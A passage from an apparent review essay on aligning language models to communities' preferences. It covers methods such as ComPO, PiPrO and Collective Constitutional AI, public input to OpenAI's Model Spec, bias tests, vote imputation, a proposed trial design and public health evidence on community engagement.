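Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. They measure success by distortion, which is the average satisfaction a group could have had from its own best fixed mixture of responses, divided by what it got. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as that mixture. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average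 distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Picking one of four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, so this is only a first test.

Their mathematics also shows how much comparisons leave out. With unlimited data, the guaranteed limit on a group's distortion approaches

(b / 2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the option that satisfies them more. The limit is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.5 at b = 5, so it gets worse as people become more decisive. Somebody who always picks their favourite gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot, while somebody who wavers reveals that the two options are close. No method can improve on this limit in the worst case, when group membership reveals nothing about preferences. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite, however, the distortion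 can approach 1. A useful group label is therefore one that predicts preferences, and nationality did this poorly in Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey.

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested Community Preference Optimization (ComPO), a simpler way to give groups different answers, on real communities' votes. They put the name of a subreddit in front of each question, both when they trained a model on example answers and when they trained it on preferences with DPO. The model can learn to answer the same question differently after "r/Conservative" than after "r/askliberal". All the communities share one model, so a small community can benefit from what the model learns about language and facts from the others.

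Their dataset, ComPRed, has 1,371,271 training pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. Early comments collect more upvotes because people see them for longer, so the researchers counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other in its pair and had at least twice as many upvotes. They removed pairs in which one comment was far longer than the other, and held back 18,479 questions for testing.

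GPT-4 then judged which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. The first comparison is between ComPO and ordinary DPO without the name. The second is a control, in which the researchers gave the ComPO model the name of a random subreddit on the same subject:

| Subject | Subreddits | Training pairs | Right name beats no name | Random name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
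| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The control is the more convincing test. Both sets of answers come from the same trained model, so the scores would be about 50% if the name had no effect. All the scores are lower, and the drop is largest in politics, where communities presumably differ most. But the effect is modest, since in finance a random name still produced the better answer nearly half the time.

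Preference training was essential, because adding the community's name while training only on example answers made little difference in most subjects. The name also helped less when the question already revealed the community. A chatbot for speakers of a small language might therefore gain little from the name, because the language of the question identifies them, while one for a clinic in Bangalore whose patients write in English could gain more.

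Kumar and colleagues also collected 717 human judgments across eight subreddits. ComPO's answers won 46.5% of the time and DPO's 37.1%, with the rest ties. The lead was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. All the judges predicted what members would upvote instead of giving their own preference. Where more than three people had judged a subreddit, the researchers kept the three who agreed most, which overstates how much the judges agreed.

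A subreddit's upvotes hide its internal disagreements because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes. ComPO keeps the majority outside a community from overriding its preferences, but doesn't give minorities within the community the same protection. Kumar and colleagues warn that it could also reinforce stereotypes and create echo chambers. Nobody in the 187 subreddits helped run the research, so ComPO is best seen as a training method that a community partnership could use. The partnership would replace upvotes with comparisons from members who had agreed to supply them.

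### A dial between patients and physicians

A health project might prefer to combine the community's judgments with physicians' in a single answer. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn how much weight each group's judgments should get. They present it as a tool for community-based participatory research, but their study simulated 10,000 cases and had no real participants.

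Each case has one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes their medication. A language model, Llama 3.1, wrote a community version and a physician version of the case, and the researchers converted both into lists of numbers. A small neural network turns each version into a score. The method then combines the two:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the physician version counts, to 1, where only the community version counts. The combined score becomes a prediction of the outcome.

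Simulated feedback then adjusts α. Community feedback covers every case, but the researchers reversed some of it at random. Physician feedback covers only some cases, and the researchers biased it towards reporting that patients take their medication. The method tries different values of α and shifts towards those whose predictions agree better with the feedback.

The learned weight moved in a sensible direction, towards the physicians when the community feedback was noisier and towards the community when the physicians were more biased. It stayed near one half when both sources were poor, but often went nearly to 0 or 1 when only one was. Templin and colleagues also tried fixed values of α and found that prediction error was lowest between about 0.4 and 0.6. The learned weight went wrong because the method rewarded agreement with the feedback instead of accuracy. The noise affected only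 the feedback, so both versions of the case presumably still held useful information, and an extreme weight discarded half of it.

The more basic difficulty for a community is that PiPrO scores both sides against one true outcome. In Coyne's terms, it treats their judgments as evidence about a fact. That is reasonable for predicting whether patients will take a pill, but questions such as who should hear a diagnosis first have no true outcome. If the developer used the physicians' practice as the "truth", PiPrO would treat the judgments of a community that consistently disagreed as noisy and give them less weight.

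PiPrO has the advantage that α is a single visible number, which partners could discuss and set themselves instead of letting the method learn it. Its value would probably need to vary by question.

### Testing whether the judgments are usable

Before training on this data, a project can test annotators' consistency by repeating questions, which can take fewer checks than comparing their answers with an expert's. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to tell careful annotators from those who sometimes guess. With that much checking, the project might as well pay the expert to do the annotation. The number is high because most pairs in those datasets were close calls, on which careful people often disagree.

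Repeated questions also clear up an ambiguity in the opening example. "The community prefers A 20% of the time" could mean that each of the 100 members picks A one time in five, or that 20 members always prefer A and 80 always prefer B. Both cases produce the same reward gap of −1.39, but members would repeat their choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) in the first case and nearly always in the second. In the second case, a community-only model would override the preferences of the 20 members who prefer A, much as pooling overrode the community's.

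Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing views, but two per person are enough under fairly mild conditions. A project should therefore ask each person several questions and link that person's answers using a code instead of a name.

The developer next tests whether a reward model can predict judgments withheld from training. It's best to withhold every answer given by some of the participants, because otherwise the model may only be learning those individuals' habits. The results also need to be reported separately for each group. In the opening example, a model that always predicts A is right 74% of the time overall but only 20% of the time for the community. If the community's members waver, even a perfect model would be right only 80% of the time for them, so 75% would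 be excellent.

Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation shows how overall accuracy can hide a reward model's failure on a smaller group. A single model trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42%, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%. Most of the drop had already occurred at two to one, when accuracy for the smaller group was 49%. The researchers tested on equal numbers from each group, so overall accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. If their test set had had the same ten-to-one mix as the training data, overall accuracy would still have been 69%.

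Accuracy can also understate how useful a signal is. In ComPRed, adding the subreddit's name raised a reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, to between 64% and 66%, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers in every subject.

How much data a project needs depends on how divided people are. For a single pair, the 95% margin of error on the reward gap is about

1.96 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

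where n is the number of independent annotators and p is the share who prefer A. With all 100 community members, the gap in the example is −1.39 give or take 0.49. With a workshop of 24, it would be give or take 1.0, which still makes it fairly clear that the community prefers B. A close split is much harder to detect. It would take about 600 people to distinguish 54% support from an even division.

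A reward model also has to handle prompts and responses that nobody has judged, and there is no simple formula for that. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so if a community supplies a tenth of the data, the whole dataset must be ten times as large to give that community the same assurance as the population as a whole. Kumar and colleagues leave open how much data a community needs, although ComPRed averages about 7,300 pairs per subreddit, five times what the 24-person workshop produced. A project can check whether it has enough data by training on a quarter of the comparisons, then half, then all of them. If accuracy on withheld judgments from the community is still climbing, more data would probably help. If it has levelled off at a low figure, the project probably needs clearer questions or better candidate responses.

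### Filling in missing votes

One way to make up for a shortage of judgments is to predict the missing ones. Online consultation platforms already do this, because thousands of participants can submit more proposals than anyone could read. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) examines how these predictions affect the views attributed to groups. It uses 14 consultations, including four new ones with almost 90,000 participants and over a million votes. In the largest, on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals. That is about 0.4% of the possible votes, so predictions would make up the other 99.6% of a completed table.

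Researchers usually judge a prediction method by how many hidden votes it predicts correctly. Lequeu and colleagues use a small invented example to show that a method can get 75% of them right and still cut a popular proposal's approval from 80% to 40%. So they also checked whether the approval rates stayed plausible and whether groups kept their views.

The most accurate method ranked only fifth at keeping approval rates plausible and sixth at preserving groups' views, so accuracy was a poor guide to both. A sound method should predict approval rates within the 95% confidence interval from the real votes for about 95% of proposals, but no method did so on any consultation. The researchers also measured, for each proposal, the largest change the predictions made to any group's approval rate. Even with the best method, this change averaged 21.7 percentage points. A change that large can turn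 a group's support for a proposal into opposition, though some of it may arise because a few hidden votes can greatly shift a small group's approval rate.

With more votes per person, the predictions were more accurate and distorted groups' views less. But the overall approval rates became hardly more plausible, which suggests that the methods themselves are part of the problem.

The opening example shows how this could happen to a local community. Suppose only 30 of its 100 members have compared A and B, and 6 of them prefer A. If a developer fills in the other 70 judgments using the overall rate of 74%, the community appears to prefer A by 58% to 42%, even though 80% of the members who made the comparison preferred B. The platform Polis fills gaps with each proposal's average vote before it sorts participants into opinion groups. More sophisticated methods use the votes of people with similar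 voting records.

A reward model similarly predicts people's judgments whenever it scores a response that no community member has seen. A project can test these predictions in the same way, by comparing the predicted share of each group that prefers a response with the actual share in withheld judgments. A partnership can still use predicted votes to decide which members to ask next, as long as it counts only the votes that people cast.

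## Whether models tuned on community input serve those communities better

A reward model can predict a community's judgments accurately and still be used to train a chatbot that its members dislike. To find out whether the chatbot serves them better, someone, ideally a community member, has to compare it with an alternative. Few projects have trained a model, and those that have mostly relied on outsiders or software to judge it.

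### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In the most complete case, a 2023 project run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Americans contributed principles for an Anthropic model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, though its tools didn't allow matching on race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data.

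Participants used a version of the consultation platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements because people in pilots without examples had often been confused about what to propose. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

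Polis sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller scores 0.57. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

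*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, welcomes the result but calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring does let the smaller group block a principle that the larger one wants, but it protects only the minorities that the sorting identifies. For example, a statement with 90% support in both groups would go into the constitution even if everyone who objected to it had the same disability.

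Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for an AI judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seed. These were the main results:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
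|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Elo ratings turn wins and losses into points. A 22-point lead means that people would choose the model trained on Anthropic's constitution over the one trained on public input about 53% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Public input therefore reduced the model's ability little, if at all.

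The bias result is the most encouraging. BBQ measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The drop in bias was especially large for disability. The public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, includes a principle favoring responses that suit people with disabilities. That principle may have contributed to the drop, but *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also compared only one model per constitution, so chance variation in training could explain part of the difference.

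Another test measured how closely the models' answers matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The public model scored two to three percentage points lower than the other model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, which fits the public's request for impartiality. A model can therefore match a group's opinions less closely because it is doing what the group asked. The public model gave fuller answers to questions of evidence, however. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

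The people who wrote the constitution didn't rate either model. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from American crowd workers, who made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The experiment also tests the constitution's content, not the effect of participation. Huang and colleagues found that roughly half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, which is more than Peter and Devlin's account suggests. Anthropic's staff could have written the principle about disability themselves but hadn't, which is the best argument for asking the public.

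The researchers made most of the decisions themselves. They chose whom to ask, which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off, how to word the principles, which prompts to train on and how to test the result. They left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Anthropic then decided which principles to adopt in later models.

### Later public input at OpenAI

OpenAI has since asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses.

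OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people fairly often regardless of the Spec.

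Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviews decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more personally tailored political content and deferred a decision on erotica for adults. A reasonable argument for the refusal is that someone who ranks one answer at a time can't see how a million tailored messages would affect an election. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't respond.

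This exercise changed the written rules, but not necessarily a released model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) said that staff from across the company approve the final text and that released models don't yet fully follow it. The revised rules probably influenced later training, but OpenAI didn't measure a model before and after the public's changes. The effects of Meta's Community Alignment are even harder to trace because Zhang and colleagues released it as a public dataset, which any developer can train on without telling anyone.

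A further study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria that the August participants had written. For each prompt, participants could say what a good answer should do or avoid and rate how much this mattered to them. The researchers cleaned up these criteria, published about 15,000 of them for 986 prompts, and then tested whether they predicted what people liked. For 140 prompts, a language model rewrote the most popular answer in two ways. One rewrite added the crowd's criteria step by step, while the other went through the same number of revisions but aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity.

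The plain rewrite is a useful control because people might prefer any answer that a model had revised three times. The researchers asked 982 people to rank both rewrites and the original. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, and this held for both returning participants and 297 newcomers. The criteria matched the average ranking of everyone who saw a prompt on about 75% of pairs. This figure is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

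Hitzig and colleagues rewrote answers to meet a community's criteria and left the model unchanged. A community with little money could do the same before paying for training. If its members don't prefer the rewritten answers, a model trained on the same criteria is unlikely to please them either.

### Supplying local knowledge without training

Models can use some local knowledge without fine-tuning. Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Collective Narrative Grounding*, propose storing residents' stories in a database that a model searches before it answers. This method, called retrieval, changes the information the model receives but not the model.

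The researchers developed the idea in three workshops with 24 Atlanta residents. Facilitators projected a satellite image onto a table covered with paper, and the residents traced the neighbourhood, marked places that mattered to them and told stories about those places. One resident described walking home for almost an hour in muddy boots after a festival, because there was no proper sidewalk. Under the researchers' plan, software extracts the place, the time and any factual claims from each story, and residents check the result. They can also mark a story as disputed or withdraw it.

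The researchers tested GPT-5 on 20 factual questions from the workshops without giving it any of the stories. A community member and a researcher judged the answers separately, then settled their disagreements. They found four answers fully correct, twelve vague or partly correct, and three wrong, which leaves one unaccounted for. Typical errors included confusing nearby places and naming the wrong local official.

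In most of the failures, the stories contained the missing fact, as expected when the questions and stories come from the same workshops. The researchers didn't repeat the test after giving the model the stories, so they haven't shown that retrieval would fix the errors. It probably would fix some of them, since a model given the name of a local official can usually repeat it. It's less clear what the model would do with two residents' conflicting accounts of whether an area is safe after dark.

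Residents can withdraw a story far more easily from a retrieval database than from a trained model, because the operator can delete the story and the model will no longer retrieve it. Retrieval also suits facts, such as where women can safely rest outdoors. Fine-tuning may be better for habits that should apply to every answer, such as how gently to give bad news, although a developer could try written instructions first.

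### A bias test from a community survey

In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) let a community define the harm a test should measure. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had hurt them, and drew 182 descriptions from the answers. They combined these with names and identities to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair makes the same hostile claim about a queer person and about a straight or cisgender one. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the claim about the queer person, so the ideal score is 50. The average for 20 models was 66.5.

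The researchers then trained 16 of the models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or tweets with related hashtags. Their earlier paper, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), had predicted that text by queer people about themselves would work better than mainstream news about them. The average score fell to 57.2 with news and 49.5 with tweets, which seems to confirm the prediction.

However, an average near 50 can hide large errors in both directions. Training on tweets pushed eight of the 16 models below 50, so they now applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

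| | Before training | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Models below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Tweets and news articles both helped a good deal, but the tweets' advantage shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.7 when measured by distance from 50. Tweets brought ten models closer to 50 than news did, and news did better for the other six. Tweets and articles also differ in style and length, and the researchers selected tweets by hashtag without checking who wrote them. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a community's own words work better than other people's words about it.

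The benefits also varied within the community. Training helped nonbinary and asexual people less than most other groups, and training on news articles increased the average bias against asexual people, who already faced the most bias. The survey's respondents were mostly American and younger than the community as a whole. They supplied the content of the test, but software scored it, and none of them judged whether the retrained models had become better to use.

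### How well models already guess

A community might not need to train a model if existing models can infer its members' preferences from a description of it. Lin and Wei (2026) tested this in *CommunityBench*, using 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities and 17 models. In the main task, a model read a profile of the community, a post and about four replies, then picked the reply it predicted members liked best. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly most often, 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When models predicted how support was divided among the replies, the highest average rank correlation with the estimated order was only 0.17.

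GPT-4o picked the community's favourite reply 39% of the time, but it could identify which community a discussion came from 84% of the time. It identified the community nearly as well when Lin and Wei hid which replies members preferred, presumably because it recognised the subject and vocabulary. A chatbot that uses a community's slang and knows its favourite topics could therefore seem to understand its members while guessing poorly at what they want.

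Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which also have the most trouble collecting enough judgments to train on. Giving the models real conversations instead of a summary improved the results, so a community could start by supplying examples of its conversations.

The scores probably understate the models' knowledge. Reddit publishes only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate both numbers. Replies that more people saw also had an advantage. There are fewer than two items per community on average, too few to measure a model's knowledge of any particular one. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

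Lin and Wei also fine-tuned a small model on the Reddit data. It predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model that received only their demographic details. This suggests the training taught it something about groups of people, but nobody asked members of the Reddit communities whether they preferred its answers.

### Who judged the results

No project here asked a community to choose between a model trained on its own judgments and one trained on somebody else's. Kumar and colleagues' ComPO came fairly close, but many of its human judges didn't use the subreddit in question.

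| Project | What the input changed | What it was compared with | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A trained model | The same training with Anthropic's constitution | Crowd workers and automatic tests |
| CoVal | Rewritten answers | The original answers and plain rewrites | Earlier participants and newcomers |
| Collective Narrative Grounding | Nothing yet | No comparison; GPT-5 answered without the stories | One community member and one researcher |
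| WinoQueer | 16 trained models | The models before training, and after training on news | Automatic scoring on the community's test |
| ComPO | A trained model | The same training without the community's name | GPT-4 and people, some of them members |

Two local health projects, the Bangalore study and Hamna and colleagues' project, collected judgments from people a health chatbot might serve, but neither used those judgments to train a model.

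### A trial that would isolate participation

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot for its patients. If it compared a model built with a community partnership against an untuned one, a win for the partnership wouldn't show much, because almost any sensible fine-tuning might have helped. A better trial would train three models from the same starting point and compare all four:

| Model | Who compares the responses | Who controls the prompts, candidate responses and aggregation rule |
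|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Nobody | Nobody |
| Outside annotators | Crowd workers from elsewhere | The developer |
| Local consultation | A random sample of local people | The developer |
| Partnership | Another random sample of local people | The developer and community partners together |

The difference between the untuned model and the one tuned on outside annotators' judgments measures the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the outsiders with local people shows whether it matters whose judgments the developer uses. The difference between the consultation and partnership models shows what sharing control adds. The developer would tune each model with the same number of comparisons and the same training method, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The two local groups would also need equal pay and discussion time. Otherwise, the partnership model might do better only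 because its annotators were less hurried.

Training the models on the same number of comparisons ignores the difference in price. In the earlier illustrative budget, a workshop comparison cost 12 times as much in participants' pay as one from the crowd. The trial could therefore include a second outside model, trained on as many comparisons as the partnership's full budget would buy. If local people liked that model as much as the partnership's, a developer who cared only about the quality of the answers would have no reason to pay for a partnership. The community might still have a right to decide how its chatbot behaves, but a preference test can't settle that question.

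The judges should be local people who haven't worked on any of the models. They would compare two answers to each question without knowing which model produced which. The clinic would collect the questions from patients before the trial began, so that neither the developer nor the partners could pick ones that suited their model. Clinicians would check the same answers for safety, since judges might prefer unsafe advice, such as taking antibiotics for a cold. In a later round, judges could learn which model their neighbours had helped to make, to test whether they trusted it more.

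The number of judges is manageable. If 55% of judgments truly favour the partnership model over the consultation model, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting this is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 784

If each person judges ten pairs and each person's answers are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the earlier formula for repeated answers raises the requirement to about 1,490 judgments from 149 people. Detecting a 60% preference would require only 38 people.

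Including enough communities is harder. A single partnership might succeed because it had an unusually good facilitator, and adding judges wouldn't reveal that. Suppose the preference for partnership models averages 55% across communities, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with unlimited judges in each community, the trial would need about 22 communities for the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. At $12,480 per workshop, the full cost in the illustrative budget, the partnerships' data would cost about $275,000. The other models, the training and the judging would add to that, and 1,440 comparisons per community might be too few to train on. Still, $275,000 is little more than half the price of a commercial data contract that Lambert considers small.

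## What public health trials show about sharing decisions with communities

Nobody has run that four-model trial, but public health researchers have run similar ones since at least the 1990s. They have compared programmes that involve local people with programmes that don't, and measured whether more people gave up smoking or got vaccinated. None of these studies used preference data, but they can still show whether sharing decisions tends to improve a service, and how easily researchers can mistake the effects of extra training or attention for the effects of participation.

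### An average over 131 studies

*The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) combined 131 studies, each with a comparison group that had little or no community engagement. Of these, 113 took place in the United States, and nearly all date from the 1990s or 2000s. In some, a community identified a health problem and organised to deal with it, while in others professionals designed the programme and local volunteers delivered it.

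The studies measured outcomes as different as breastfeeding and exercise, so O'Mara-Eves and colleagues converted each result to a common scale:

d = (average in the engaged programme − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The average effect on health behaviour was d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from an engaged programme would do better than one from the comparison group about 59% of the time. The average effect on health itself, such as weight or blood pressure, was about half as large, at 0.16.

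The programmes' effects on behaviour varied a lot. After allowing for chance, their standard deviation was about 0.30, nearly as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one programme in seven did worse than its comparison group. One partnership's success would therefore be weak evidence of how well the next will do.

Most of the studies also can't separate the effect of engagement from that of the rest of the programme, because their comparison groups received usual care, a different programme or nothing at all. Engagement was the sole difference in only 13 studies, which gave an average effect of 0.34, almost identical to the 0.33 from the others. This similarity probably doesn't mean that engagement produces the whole effect, because the others' average also includes the effect of the programmes' content and should be higher unless that content was useless.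 It's more likely that 13 studies are too few to give a precise answer, or that they tested different kinds of programme. In the example O'Mara-Eves and colleagues give of a study that isolates engagement, peers or non-peers taught healthy eating from the same materials, which tests the effect of who delivers a programme rather than who makes the decisions.

The type of engagement seemed to make some difference:

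| How the community took part | Average effect on behaviour (d) | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members delivered the programme | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 38 |
| Members collaborated on the design | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 | 16 |
| The community identified the need | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 17 |
| Designers consulted members | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 27 |
| Other | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 7 |

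The differences between these types were not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Programmes that members delivered were also much smaller, averaging about 310 participants, compared with 1,925 where members collaborated on the design. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues suspect that the smaller programmes offered more personal contact, which could explain their larger effect.

The comparison between collaboration and consultation is the most relevant to fine-tuning, because it resembles the difference between partnering with local people and surveying them. Collaboration is ahead by 0.07, but the intervals in the table imply a margin of error of about 0.23 either way. The studies therefore don't show that sharing design decisions is better than asking for opinions, though they don't rule out a fairly large advantage.

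There is even less evidence that the benefits last. Twenty studies measured behaviour again after the programme ended, and their average effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.34. Results varied so much that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues don't consider this average very meaningful. The benefits may still last, but finding out requires trials that keep measuring behaviour after the programme ends.

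The overall result held up reasonably well in other checks. Only 59 of the studies assigned people or groups at random, but randomised and non-randomised studies gave similar results. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues think their search reduced this problem because it drew on reviews that had looked for unpublished reports.

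### Vaccination and the amount of engagement

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement in Vaccination Promotion*, reviewed 20 more recent studies of vaccination, an outcome that is easier to count. In those with a comparison group, vaccination rates were 18 percentage points higher with engagement (95% confidence interval 7 to 29). Much of this difference came from one hepatitis B trial, which Xie and colleagues rated as having a high risk of bias. When they excluded it, the difference fell to 8 points.

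Twelve of the 20 studies had no control group and only compared vaccination rates before and after the programme. Before-and-after comparisons gave a larger average gain of 34 points, but this includes any increase that would have happened without the programme. In both analyses, real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for at least 98% of the variation in results by the usual measure.

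Xie and colleagues also examined whether more community engagement was associated with larger gains in vaccination. They counted how many of four tasks community partners helped with: recruiting participants, developing the programme, carrying it out and collecting data. Vaccination rates rose by 49 points in studies where partners helped with all four, by 45 points where they helped with three, and by 15 points where they helped with one or two.

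The study designs undermine this apparently strong argument for deeper participation. None of the three studies in which partners did all four tasks had a control group, while five of the seven with the least engagement did. One of the three also concerned COVID-19 vaccination, which was rising in most places at the time regardless of community engagement.

Counting tasks is also a poor way to measure power. A developer could have local people recruit annotators, run the sessions and collect the comparisons without letting them choose any of the prompts. By Xie and colleagues' count, this would be moderate engagement because it covers three of the four tasks, but it would be consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

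None of the 20 studies reported a cost analysis, so a developer can't use them to judge whether a workshop that costs many times as much as crowd work is worth the money.

### What partners report about their own projects

Other researchers have studied power more directly by asking partners how they share it. Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Participatory Health Research*, surveyed people working on federally funded US projects and analysed 161 of the projects. Project leaders reported who had approved the project on the community's behalf and how they had divided the budget. Leaders and partners also rated how well they worked together and what the project had achieved.

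Partners who reported trust, respect and good leadership also tended to report working together effectively. Those who worked together effectively reported greater gains for their organisations, and these gains were associated with greater reported improvements in the community's health. A tribal government or health board gave final approval for about a quarter of the projects, and communities tended to receive a larger share of the money in these (a correlation of 0.24). But final approval was almost unrelated to reported outcomes, with correlations of −0.05 for intermediate outcomes, such as stronger organisations, and 0.01 for long-term ones, such as better health.

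Oetzel, Boursaw and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring theoretical mechanisms of community-engaged research*, repeated the exercise with 453 people from 165 projects. They combined community approval, joint decisions about resources and a shared budget into one measure, which they called structural governance. Their model links it to outcomes in three steps. Shared governance went with more community involvement in the research (0.19), involvement went with greater benefits for the partners and the partnership (0.40), and those benefits went with better projected outcomes for the community (0.88). Multiplying the steps gives an overall association of

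0.19 × 0.40 × 0.88 ≈ 0.07

so a project one standard deviation higher on shared governance would report outcomes only about 0.07 standard deviations better. The same calculation for "commitment to collective empowerment", which includes whether partners feel they have influence, gives about 0.63.

The same people rated their influence and the outcomes in the same survey, and someone enthusiastic about a project will probably rate both highly. The governance information came from a separate, more factual questionnaire for project leaders, so enthusiasm had less chance to inflate its association with the outcomes. The results therefore don't show that feeling influential matters nine times as much as having formal power.

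The surveys also can't show what caused what. Trust may help a project succeed, but success also builds trust, and an excellent coordinator could produce both. Project leaders nominated the partners who were surveyed, so unhappy partners may be missing. One question in the 2018 survey asked how much the project "did or will" improve the community's health, so answers could include improvements that hadn't happened yet. Following projects over time and checking health records would help, although neither would separate the effect of sharing power from that of a good coordinator.

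The 2022 survey is more useful for describing how partnerships work. On a scale from 0 to 1, projects averaged 0.85 for good relationships but 0.42 for shared governance. In 81 of the 165 projects, partners had skills, commitment and good relationships but weak shared governance. That combination poorly predicted strong community involvement in the research itself. A fine-tuning project could have the same problem if its workshops were friendly but the developer still chose the prompts and the aggregation rule.

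### Approval by tribal governments

Some Native nations' own governments decide whether a study can go ahead, so their power doesn't depend on researchers' willingness to share it. *Health-Related Participatory Research in American Indian and Alaska Native Communities*, a review of published studies, found that tribal councils regulated the research in 45 articles, or 25%. In other cases, approval came from health boards, school boards or tribal departments for matters such as housing and elders.

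Community approval often extends beyond the start of a study. According to *Indigenous Data Governance*, the Navajo Nation's review board has a 12-step process that requires researchers to hand over all their data at the end. In *Kipiyecipakiciipe (“coming home”)*, a study of resilience against substance use, the Shawnee Tribe keeps authority over its citizens' data, including any future use. A board of nine Shawnee adults reviews every publication before it leaves the project.

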